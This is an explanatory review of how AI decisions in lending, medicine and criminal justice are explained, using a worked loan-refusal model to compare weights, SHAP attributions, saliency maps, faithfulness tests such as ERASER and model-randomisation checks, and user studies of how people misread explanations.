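# Faithful and understandable explanations of AI decisions in medicine, law and finance

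## What it means to explain an AI decision

Hospitals, courts and banks increasingly rely on artificial intelligence (AI) systems when they make decisions about people. A system may estimate how likely a patient is to fall seriously ill, a defendant to reoffend, or a borrower to stop paying. An explanation of such a decision is an account of why the system produced that output for that person. People ask for explanations because the most accurate systems are often so complex that no one, including their builders, can follow how they turn data into an output.

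An explanation can describe the system correctly but mean nothing to a doctor, a judge or a loan applicant, or it can be easy to read but wrong about the system. Researchers disagree about how to solve these problems. Some say an explanation must first be true to the system, while others want high-stakes institutions to use only systems simple enough for people to understand. A third group would adapt each explanation to the person who receives it. Sceptics expect little from explanations and would rather test the systems and make institutions justify their decisions.

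### A loan refusal in numbers

Take an invented lender that wants to know how likely each applicant is to default, that is, to stop repaying. It uses a model, which is a mathematical rule, fitted to the records of past borrowers, that turns facts about a person into a prediction. Each fact that goes into the model is a feature, and this model has three. D is the applicant's debt-to-income ratio in units of ten percentage points, so that a ratio of 45% counts as 4.5. M is the number of missed payments and Y the number of years in the current job. The model combines them like this:

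z = −3.0 + 0.5D + 0.6M − 0.2Y

The numbers 0.5, 0.6 and −0.2 are weights. A weight sets how strongly one quantity affects another, and its sign gives the direction. Debt and missed payments raise z, while years in the job lower it. The −3.0 is a fixed starting value.

The result, z, is the log-odds of default. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. Statisticians use it because a sum like the one above can be any number, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the log-odds into a probability p. Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 50%, positive values mean more than 50% and negative values mean less. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so one more missed payment, which adds 0.6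 to z, makes the odds of default about 1.8 times as high, whatever else is in the applicant's file.

The applicant has a debt-to-income ratio of 45%, two missed payments and one year in the job. The log-odds of default are therefore z = −3.0 + 2.25 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.25, which is a probability of about 56%. The lender refuses anyone above 30%, or log-odds of about −0.85, so it refuses this applicant.

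A gradient is how fast the output changes when an input changes by a very small amount. For z, the gradient of each feature is its weight. For the probability, the gradient also depends on the applicant's current default probability. At 56%, one extra percentage point of debt-to-income raises that probability by about 1.2 percentage points, while at 5% it adds only about a quarter of a point. An attribution is a score for how much a feature pushed one particular output up or down. The simplest version here multiplies each weight by the applicant's value for that feature, which gives +2.25 for debt, +1.2 for missed payments and −0.2 for time in the job. These scores compare the applicant with a reference point, here an imaginary person who has zero for every feature, and a different reference point would give different scores.

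The lender's model is interpretable, meaning that a person can follow it by hand from input to output. Many models in use have too many weights for that. For these, researchers have built post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model has produced its output. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, divides an output among the features by averaging each feature's contribution over the orders in which the features could be added. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) see some irony in using a second complicated algorithm to explain the first.

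The two types are less distinct than they sound. *Machine Learning Models Explanations As Interpretations of Evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues) places all models on a continuum by how much effort a person needs to understand them. A short formula and one with four hundred terms are both readable in principle, but the longer one takes more effort to understand.

### Faithful, plausible, comprehensible

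In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text), Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst kind, because the ruling depends on it.

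A faithful explanation gives the model's actual basis for a decision, even if that basis is poor. Rizzo and colleagues recall an image classifier that learned to recognise huskies by the snow around them. A faithful explanation of its answer mentions the snow. An explanation that pointed to the ears and muzzle would give better grounds for identifying a husky, but would misstate how the classifier reached its answer. Martens and colleagues make a similar distinction in lending between why the system denied someone credit and why that person is not creditworthy.

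Jacovi and Goldberg mention readability as a further quality but do not define it. A usable definition comes from *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018), which considers one model made of if-then rules more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. By extension, an explanation is comprehensible to the extent that its intended reader can understand it and draw correct conclusions from it. Researchers can test this with questions that have right and wrong answers, but not by asking readers whether they like the explanation.

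A rule can be easy to understand without being plausible. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which is easy to apply but not believable. They also ran a crowdsourced study in which 390 participants gave nearly 3,000 judgments on rules that a computer had learned from data in four domains. Participants showed no preference for shorter rules, and in two of the domains they leaned towards longer ones. The study measured which rules people found plausible, not which ones they would have applied correctly, but its results are a reason not to assume that a short explanation will persuade.

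An explanation can be faithful but unreadable, as it would be if the lender sent the refused applicant only this line: log-odds 0.25, debt +2.25, missed payments +1.2, job tenure −0.2, cutoff −0.85. Every figure is right, but few applicants could work out from them what they would have to change. Martens and colleagues describe a very similar case, in which a lender gives a customer with no technical training a SHAP explanation as the reason for a refusal.

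An explanation can be easy to understand but unfaithful to the model. Suppose a lender attributes a refusal to "employment stability", which its model doesn't use. The applicant understands this explanation at once. She may then stay in a job she dislikes for a year to improve her next application, and gain nothing.

A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, doubt the others and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

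Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the model, so it loses information, and a determined critic can always find an input on which the two diverge. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and kind of input. They apply the same standard to models that their makers call inherently interpretable, because that label is a claim that has to be checked.

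### MYCIN and Michalski

The problem dates back at least to MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on bacterial infections by applying rules collected from medical experts. When a question appeared, the physician could type WHY to see, in English, the rule that the program was trying to apply. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The rule shown is that, given traits of the organism already established by laboratory findings, if the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that it belongs to a particular family of bacteria. Typing HOW and a line number showed the grounds for that line, down to facts that the physician had entered earlier. These explanations were about as faithful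 as explanations get, because the English text was a translation of the rule that the program ran.

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes Clancey's attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, and his surprise at how little the program's explanations helped them. One rule forbids tetracycline, an antibiotic, for patients under eight. The drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the program did not contain that reason, so a student who asked why could get only the rule. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls an essay he had written years earlier, in April 1975, that asked why the tetracycline rule was so difficult to understand. He also found that physicians very often could not justify the rules they themselves followed.

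In *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, Michalski (1983) proposed a "comprehensibility postulate" for machine learning. As Martens and colleagues summarise it, people should be able to interpret the results of machine learning in natural language. Fürnkranz and colleagues note that Michalski thought this crucial, and complain that researchers have since done little about it beyond keeping models small. The postulate applies to the learned model itself, whereas post-hoc methods such as SHAP leave the model unchanged and try to make it understandable through separate explanations.

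### Three links between model and reader

Explaining a model's calculation to a person takes three steps: producing a technical explanation of it, putting that explanation into text, and getting the reader to understand the text. Any one of these steps can fail even when the other two succeed.

A technical explanation can misrepresent the model. Martens and colleagues note that running the approximate version of SHAP twice on the same decision, with different random seeds, can give two different sets of "important" features. A lender that ran it only once would not notice the discrepancy. A specialist can also misread a correct number. Rizzo and colleagues distinguish the evidence extracted from a model, such as weights or gradients, from people's interpretation of it, and they stress that the evidence has no meaning of its own. Their example is attention, a set of internal weights that a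 language model uses to combine the words of its input. Researchers commonly took a high attention weight to mean that the word was important to the output. This interpretation was plausible, but according to Rizzo and colleagues, later studies disproved it.

A text can misreport a correct technical explanation. Suppose the lender has the scores for its applicant (2.25 for debt, 1.2 for missed payments) and uses a language model to turn them into a letter. This kind of plain-language text is called a narrative. If the letter names missed payments as the heaviest factor, the narrative is wrong even though the scores are right. Translation accuracy is how closely a narrative agrees with the technical explanation it is based on. If the scores themselves are unfaithful, a letter with high translation accuracy will repeat their error.

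The last link is the reader. Suppose the letter correctly names debt as the largest factor. The applicant pays off loans until her debt ratio falls from 45% to 40%, then reapplies with everything else unchanged. Now D = 4.0 and z = 0, which gives a default probability of 50%, and the lender refuses her again. The letter contained nothing false, but it left out how far her ratio had to fall, so she guessed.

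Plausibility gives no warning at any of these points, since a fluent letter reads just as well with wrong scores behind it.

### Who receives an explanation

The correct conclusion to draw from an explanation depends on what the reader is trying to do. Developers want to find faults. They look for features the model should not rely on or errors in the data it learned from, and they can use large numbers of raw weights and scores. Auditors and regulators check whether the model complies with legal and ethical standards, which requires formal documentation and usually a view of many decisions at once. A professional user, such as a physician, judge or loan officer, must decide whether to follow the output in a single case, and may later have to defend that choice to a patient or client. The person affected wants to know why the decision was made and whether there is anything they can contest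 or change.

One explanation will rarely suit developers, customers and regulators alike. Martens and colleagues point out that the detail a developer needs can overwhelm a customer, while the simplified version for the customer may fall short of what a regulator requires. Even the same question can call for different answers depending on who asks it. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of explaining why a patient caught a disease. The doctor may find it useful to hear about the patient's medical conditions, and the patient to hear about her own habits.

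The parties' interests also differ. A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the model's decision, for instance that an income above $3,000 would have led to approval. This is about the most practical information an applicant can get, but it also reveals a threshold that the bank may want to keep private. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal, so the bank can choose which one to give. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank telling a rejected woman that a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan would together have led to approval, without disclosing that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man.

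## Why weights, gradients and attribution scores can tell a reader nothing

A lender that explains a refusal in numbers has as much choice about which explanation to give as one that picks among counterfactuals. It can rank the three features in the loan example by weight, gradient or attribution score, and can compute the attribution scores against different reference points. All of these rankings are correct, but they put different features first, and the applicant could not work out what to do next from any of them.

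Missed payments have the largest weight (0.6 each), followed by debt (0.5 per ten percentage points) and years in the job (0.2 per year, towards lower risk). The order by gradient is the same, because the gradient of the probability p is each weight multiplied by p(1 − p), which for this applicant is about 0.56 × 0.44, or 0.246. At her current values, the probability of default rises at a rate of about 15 percentage points per missed payment and 12 per ten points of debt, and falls at a rate of about 5 per year in the job.

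Neither the weights nor the gradients explain why this applicant was refused. The weights are the same for every applicant, including those who get the loan. The gradients differ between applicants only through the factor p(1 − p), which multiplies all three weights equally. Both lists therefore rank missed payments first for every applicant.

### How SHAP divides up an output

SHAP avoids this problem by starting from the applicant's own values. Its arithmetic comes from the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Here the features are the participants, and they share the model's output. The score of feature i is

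φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that does not contain i, including the empty group. The number of features is d, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model output that someone who knew only the features in S would expect. The last bracket is the change in that expectation when the person also learns feature i. The factor in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. Three features have six orderings, and i is first in two of them, so the empty group gets a weight of 2/6.

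The result is the average over orders that defines SHAP. The scores add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the output someone would expect knowing nothing about her. An exact calculation needs v for all 2^d groups. The lender's model has only eight groups, but *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026; XAI means explainable AI) includes a dataset with 54 features, which makes about 18 quadrillion. In practice, the software therefore estimates the scores from a sample.

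The formula doesn't specify what should replace a feature the person doesn't know. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight options, including a fixed reference person and random draws from past records. They note that such data rarely have a neutral reference point.

In a linear model, which simply adds up weighted features as the lender's does for the log-odds, the order makes no difference. If reference values stand in for the unknown features, learning a feature always moves the output by the same amount, and the whole formula shrinks to:

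attribution = weight × (applicant's value − reference value)

### One refusal, several correct rankings

The reference point here is the lender's average applicant, who has a debt-to-income ratio of 30%, 0.5 missed payments and five years in the job (D = 3, M = 0.5, Y = 5). The average applicant's log-odds of default are −2.2, a probability of about 10%. The refused applicant's log-odds are 0.25, so the attribution scores must add up to the difference, 2.45. The score is 0.6 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.90 for missed payments, −0.2 × (1 − 5) = 0.80 for years in the job, and 0.5 × (4.5 − 3) = 0.75 for debt.

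We can also compare her with borrowers the lender only just approved, who average a debt ratio of 32%, 1.5 missed payments and two years in the job (D = 3.2, M = 1.5, Y = 2). Their log-odds are −0.9, a probability of about 29%. Compared with them, her debt gets a score of 0.65, her missed payments 0.30 and her years in the job 0.20.

| | Weight | Gradient of the probability | Score against all zeros | Score against the average applicant | Score against the just approved |
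|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt (per ten points) | 0.5 | 0.12 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Missed payments | 0.6 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Years in job | −0.2 | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Debt has moved from last place to first, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. The average applicant is the right comparison if the question is why she is riskier than most applicants, and the just-approved borrowers are the right comparison if the question is what separates her from people who narrowly got through. The score for years in the job even changes sign between columns, because her one year is more than none but less than five. US lenders must give a refused applicant the main reasons, so the choice of reference point could decide which reasons go into her letter.

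Readers do not necessarily prefer explanations that compare a refused applicant with approved borrowers, even though people who ask "why me?" often have someone luckier in mind. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) had laypeople rate six styles of written explanation for several decisions, including a loan refusal. Some styles contrasted the person with her own past or a hypothetical version of herself, and one contrasted her with people who had received the opposite decision. In general, participants did not rate these contrastive explanations as the most preferable or understandable, and ratings varied with the reader and the decision. The ratings show which explanations people liked, but not whether they drew the right conclusions from them.

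### What a correct list leaves out

Suppose the applicant's letter lists "missed payments +0.90, time in job +0.80, debt +0.75". She doesn't know what these numbers measure. They are changes in log-odds, so the same 0.90 raises the probability of default from 10% to 21% when added to the average applicant's score, but from 34% to 56% when added after debt and time in job.

A feature's weight depends on its units. If the lender recorded debt in single percentage points, its weight would be 0.05 instead of 0.5, and debt would drop to last place in the ranking by weight, though every prediction would stay the same. SHAP scores would not change, because the applicant's distance from the reference point would grow by the same factor as the weight shrank. But *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) shows that other changes in format can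 affect them.

The applicant also can't see how far she was from approval. The cutoff is −0.85, and she missed it by 1.10. If she had only half a missed payment, like the average applicant, the top factor would be cancelled entirely and her log-odds would fall to −0.65, a probability of 34%. The lender would still refuse her. Cancelling either of the other factors alone wouldn't get her approved either, but cancelling any two would. She can't work this out from the letter, because it gives neither her total nor the cutoff.

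A high score doesn't mean that she can change the feature. Compared with the average applicant, her top two factors are missed payments, which have already happened, and time in the job, which nobody can speed up. Debt is the only factor she could reduce in the next few months, and it ranks last.

Even then, lowering a feature may not lower the applicant's actual risk of default. The lender fitted its model to records of past borrowers, so a weight reflects what was correlated with default, which may not be what caused it. Missed payments might lead to default through late fees, or they might only be a sign of unstable income. Suppose the applicant borrows from her sister to pay off a credit card, and the lender never hears of it. Her recorded debt ratio and predicted risk fall, but she owes as much as before. SHAP scores describe how the model responds to its data, so they can't show whether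 changing a feature would change the actual risk.

### Factors that act together or move together

The lender's formula is a plain sum, but many models are not, and with those, applicants with the same scores may need to take opposite actions. Suppose a rule refuses an applicant only if she has both problem A, a high debt ratio, and problem B, a recent missed payment. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, and the reference point is someone with neither problem. Learning A first leaves the output at 0, since A alone doesn't lead to a refusal. Learning A after B moves it from 0 to 1. Averaged over the two orders, A gets a score of one half, and so does B. Fixing either problem would reverse the decision, but a reader would naturally conclude from these scores that each is half of the problem and that she has to fix both.

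Now suppose that the rule refuses an applicant if either A or B holds. Learning A first moves the output from 0 to 1, while learning it second changes nothing because B has already led to a refusal. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of one half, the same as under the first rule, but this applicant has to fix both.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) proposes a test for how much this matters. The analyst trains a generalised additive model on the same data as the complex model. The additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature, so it has no interactions of this kind. If it matches the complex model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, SHAP scores are generally trustworthy for that dataset. Otherwise, SHAP is probably not a sufficient explanation. According to the paper, the gap between the two models remains extremely large for practical image and language tasks.

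Software can display interactions separately, but the displays are hard to read. *FINCH* (2025) describes a tool that plots how several features jointly affect one prediction. All the people who tested it reported a lot of experience in machine learning, yet they all struggled with the part that showed the interaction effect, though three eventually felt they understood it.

Correlated features cause a different problem. Suppose the lender adds card debt as a fourth feature. Among its customers, card debt rises and falls exactly in step with the debt ratio, and the model gives card debt a weight of zero. If the software fills in unknown features at random from past records, card debt gets a score of zero, which fits the formula. But to compute that score, the software runs the model on people who could not exist, with heavy card debt and a low debt ratio.

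The software could instead fill in only values that are consistent with the values it already has. Learning the card debt then also reveals the debt ratio, and the expected output moves by the full 0.75. Card debt comes before the debt ratio in half of the orders, so each feature gets 0.375, even though the model ignores card debt. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe this as a tension between being true to the model and being true to the data. Both versions are called Shapley values, and a reader who sees only the scores can't tell which one the lender used.

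### Saliency maps

An image can have millions of pixels, so attribution methods for image models usually present their scores as a saliency map, a heat map over the picture. Grad-CAM, one of the best-known methods, uses the network's internal pattern detectors, each of which produces a coarse grid of how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM uses gradients to calculate how much the answer being explained depends on each pattern, and multiplies that pattern's grid by the result. It then adds up the grids and keeps only the positive values.

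A saliency map sums the evidence at each location, so it shows where the evidence is but not what pattern the model detected there. A bright patch over a dog's head might come from a detector for fur, for the outline of an ear or for a collar, and the map would look the same in each case. Saliency maps are most informative when the bright patch is in the wrong place, as it would be for the classifier that recognised huskies by the snow. When the patch is in the right place, the viewer knows only that the model used something there, and tends to assume it was what a person would have used.

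The usual tests of these maps on people don't show how the network reached its decision. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) reports a study in which 43 people had to guess the object in photographs that were masked except for the regions an explanation method had highlighted. With Grad-CAM, they were right 91.7% of the time. This shows that the highlighted regions contained enough for a person to recognise the object, but not whether the network recognised it by the same details.

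### How people read the scores

Specialists misread these outputs too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed eleven data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicted income from census data. Each used either SHAP or a tool that displays a generalised additive model. The researchers had built six common faults into the task. For one, they set the age of some high earners to 38, which made predicted income jump at that age. One participant saw the jump and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Participants found 2.5 of the six faults on average. Only three of the eleven noticed that two features held the same information about education, which splits the importance of education between them.

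Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and asked them what the score axis meant in the chart for a single prediction. Across both tools combined, only 5.6% described it accurately and another 16.4% partially, while 23.4% just repeated the label and the rest did not understand it. Explaining an axis in one's own words is harder than reading off the largest bar, but readers have to know what a score measures to interpret it.

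Lay readers can often understand what a chart shows and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed explanations of disease-risk predictions to 200 people, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models were simple (a decision tree and a logistic regression, the type of formula the lender uses) and the explanations were faithful, so any mistakes arose in how people understood the explanations. With a chart of feature importance, 68% correctly understood the information it contained, compared with only 50% with a description of the model's own structure.

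Participants were much worse at recognising what an explanation did not contain. The best result was for counterfactual explanations, where only 39% noticed that the explanation gave no information about feature importance. For feature importance and model structure, people who read too much into the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied a case closer to the refused loan, an application for a higher credit card limit with a SHAP score for each feature. Four of the nine laypeople they interviewed took the size and sign of a score as a guide to what would happen if the applicant changed that feature. One said of three features with negative scores that "their values were low and we need to increase them". By that reasoning, an applicant whose high debt had counted against her should borrow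 more. Seeing two other types of explanation alongside the SHAP scores did not reliably correct such mistakes, because people tended to keep their first interpretation and look for confirmation of it.

The same researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 people. About half saw SHAP scores and answered ten questions about two new applicants. The scores were enough to answer four of the questions, and for the other six the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who received only the scores and a short description got 67.6% of the answerable questions right but recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable ones.

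Other participants had first practised with a chatbot that pointed out when the scores couldn't answer a question and then gave a more suitable explanation. They reached 80.4% and 65.7%. They also did better on the answerable questions, so a greater willingness to choose "cannot tell" would not explain all of the improvement, though it may explain some of it. When participants asked the chatbots questions that SHAP scores couldn't answer, they most often asked what the applicant could change.

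In a survey for *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople rated SHAP charts as easier to understand with accompanying text, while experts said they could read the charts directly. The survey measured how well people thought they understood the charts, and the overconfident readers in the disease-risk study would also have rated their own understanding highly.

Professionals outside medicine have had mixed reactions. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers consulted experts about the explanations people should receive under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Some called SHAP charts "uninformative" or "too difficult for me", and two thought the charts could mislead, but another said they helped in understanding the model. A few saw some value for a customer contesting a decision, because the chart would at least show her where to ask further questions.

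Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested whether SHAP scores improve decisions. In their study, 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases ranging from card fraud and credit to maternal health. They saw the model's risk score, the case data and, usually, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". None of the eight versions of the Shapley value made reviewers' decisions reliably more accurate than no explanation. Three versions made reviewers more confident, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5 to 1.6.

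Reviewers were much less likely than average to call an explanation clear when its reference point was all zeros, and more likely when the software drew each missing value independently from past records. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, contrary to the usual assumption that shorter is better.

The researchers warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Their evidence is indirect, since higher confidence without higher accuracy doesn't show that reviewers followed the model when it was wrong. The accuracy estimates are also too imprecise to rule out modest gains or losses. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) says the wider evidence on whether explanations help users is mixed, and that explanations have sometimes reduced overreliance and improved decisions.

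## The view that an explanation must first be true to the model

Researchers who put faithfulness first want to know that an explanation describes the model correctly before they ask whether it helps anyone. Suppose the two missed payments in the refused applicant's file belong to someone with a similar name. Without them, her log-odds would be −0.95, a default probability of about 28%, and the lender would approve her. If her letter lists missed payments as a reason, she can check the record and dispute it. If it instead cites something that played no part in the decision, such as how long she has lived at her address, she may prove that the lender's record of her address is wrong and still be refused.

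Auditors face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), all scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, describe a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the background of the image to separate sick from healthy patients. A heat map that highlights the background looks wrong to a radiologist, but it correctly shows what the classifier is doing, so someone can fix the classifier. A map that highlighted the tumour would reassure people and leave the fault in place. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people who rely on misleading explanations may deploy racially biased models. Someone can also deliberately make a biased model look fair by manipulating its post-hoc explanations, a practice called fairwashing.

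Rizzo and colleagues take this position for biomedicine. They want faithfulness built into every explanation method, and call plausibility important but not indispensable.

### Why human approval can't settle it

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. People can instead judge an explanation's plausibility, meaning whether they would accept the reason it gives.

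They also rule out comparing explanations with reasons that people have already marked as correct. When a model gets something wrong, a faithful explanation has to show how it went wrong, so it need not match the reasons a person would give for the right answer. Some systems train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote, so it learns to produce similar ones, with no guarantee that the model reasoned that way. A language model's account of its own answer raises a similar worry.

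### Removing features and keeping them

If people can't judge faithfulness, researchers have to test it on the model itself. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven text datasets for comparing explanations, defines two measures. Let m(x) be the probability the model assigns to its answer for input x, and let r be the features the explanation marks as important.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

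sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the real reasons should lower the model's confidence. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be close to zero, because confidence should barely fall when only the real reasons are kept.

The lender's formula needs a value for every feature, so "removing" a feature here means replacing its value with the average applicant's. The table compares three possible explanations of the refused applicant's 56% probability of default, one of which names a fact the model doesn't use.

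| Explanation names | Probability without these features | Comprehensiveness | Probability with these features alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 34% | 0.22 | 21% | 0.35 |
| Missed payments and years in job | 19% | 0.37 | 38% | 0.18 |
| Time at her address | 56% | 0 | 10% | 0.46 |

The false explanation gets the worst score on both measures. But an explanation that named all three features would get the best possible scores, 0.46 and 0, without showing which features mattered. A fair comparison therefore needs explanations of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues set the length for each dataset at the average number of words that people had marked. They also calculated versions of the measures that average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

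Together, the two measures can distinguish cases that SHAP scores can't. SHAP gives problem A a score of one half both when a refusal requires A and B together and when either is enough. If the refusal requires both, an explanation that names only A has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 1, because removing A reverses the refusal but A alone doesn't cause it. If either problem is enough, both measures are 0. Someone who looked only at comprehensiveness would then wrongly conclude that A played no part in the refusal.

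A more serious weakness is that removal creates inputs unlike any the model was trained on. If a film review loses half its words, the model's confidence may fall because the review no longer makes sense, regardless of which words were removed. With tabular data, the result depends on the replacement values. When the average applicant's values replace the missing ones, removing missed payments lowers the probability by 22 points and removing debt lowers it by 18. When zeros are used instead, the order reverses, and removing debt lowers the probability by 44 points and removing missed payments by 28. The test therefore depends on the same choice of reference point that made the attribution scores ambiguous.

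Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed one remedy, "remove and retrain", in which the model is trained again with and without the features in question so that it learns to handle missing features. Krishna and colleagues object that people who need explanations often have no access to the model. Retraining also produces a different model from the one that refused the applicant.

Even with these faults, the tests can expose a difference between what persuades people and what influences a model. For one of the ERASER datasets, doctors marked the supporting passages in articles about clinical trials. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words by attention, and the ranking matched the doctors' passages far better than chance (0.506 out of 1, compared with 0.014 for random rankings). Yet removing the top-ranked words affected the model no more than removing random ones. That model was poor at its task,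 so the result may not hold for good ones.

On film reviews, where the model did very well, attention again agreed best with people. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's answers on many slightly altered copies of an input, agreed with people less but scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against attention's 0.129).

### Randomising the model

Another way to test an explanation method is to change the model and leave the input alone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, took a trained image network and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. At each stage they recomputed the saliency map for the same picture and compared it with the original map. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what the network has learned.

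The lender could run this check on its letters. Suppose its software names whichever facts about an applicant are furthest from the average. Because the software never uses the lender's three weights, the letters would stay the same if the lender replaced those weights with random numbers. Real attribution scores would change. With weights of 0.1, −0.3 and 0.4, the applicant's scores against the average applicant would go from all positive to 0.15 for debt, −0.45 for missed payments and −1.60 for years in the job.

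Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values when working back through the network, produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the network Adebayo and colleagues had randomised. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which can be memorised but teach a network nothing general. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. The maps from methods that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp transitions and involves no model.

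Some methods, such as Integrated Gradients, gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from the reference point to the input, then multiplies it by the difference between the two. Because this multiplication includes the picture itself, the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps after many layers had become random, but the signs of the scores no longer bore any relation to the original ones. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points to this conflict, in which a numerical measure detects a change that a person looking at the maps would miss.

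Passing the test shows only that an explanation depends on the model's weights. If the lender's software multiplied every attribution score by −1, the scores would still change with the weights, but every one would have the wrong sign. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new image classifier and treats the large change in its maps as a sign that they highlight what the model actually uses, which is more than the test can support.

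Failing a sanity check isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. Its experiments used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, so a good map had to pick out that object. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the check.

### Combining the tests

More recent work combines several checks. Lago and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method on a transparent model, such as a decision tree, where anyone can compare the explanation with the calculation. The lender's formula could serve as such a model, though a method that works on a formula with three weights may not work on a model with millions.

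They also tested two heat-map methods, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM, on a network that detects lesions in mammograms. The 150 images were synthetic, so the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was. They altered the network and the images and tracked changes in both the maps and the network's accuracy. When they masked the region that Eigen CAM highlighted most, the map changed but the network remained accurate, which suggests that the network had not relied on that region. With Ablation CAM, the maps and the accuracy deteriorated together, a difference the researchers would have missed if they had checked only the maps.

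Lago and colleagues suggest an order for such tests: first whether explanations stay stable under small changes to the input, then plausibility, then faithfulness, and finally usefulness to clinicians. Someone who puts faithfulness first would object to testing plausibility before it. The heat map that exposed the classifier's reliance on background information would do badly on plausibility, and evaluators could reject it before checking whether it was true to the model. But Lago and colleagues also say that evaluators should measure plausibility and faithfulness independently, and they set no pass mark for either.

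### When the methods disagree

People may not use the tests that exist for explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction. Twenty-one said the methods often disagreed. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one method and weighed against it according to another.

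The researchers turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also hold the same position. The refused applicant's top two features are missed payments and debt when ranked by weight, but missed payments and years in the job when ranked by attribution against the average applicant, so feature agreement is 0.5. If we compare that attribution with the one against just-approved borrowers, using all three features, feature agreement is 1 because the features are the same, and rank agreement is 0 because each has a different position.

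They then compared six methods on several kinds of data. One dataset contained 4,937 defendants with risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, and another contained 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, which has 20 features instead of seven. They also disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression.

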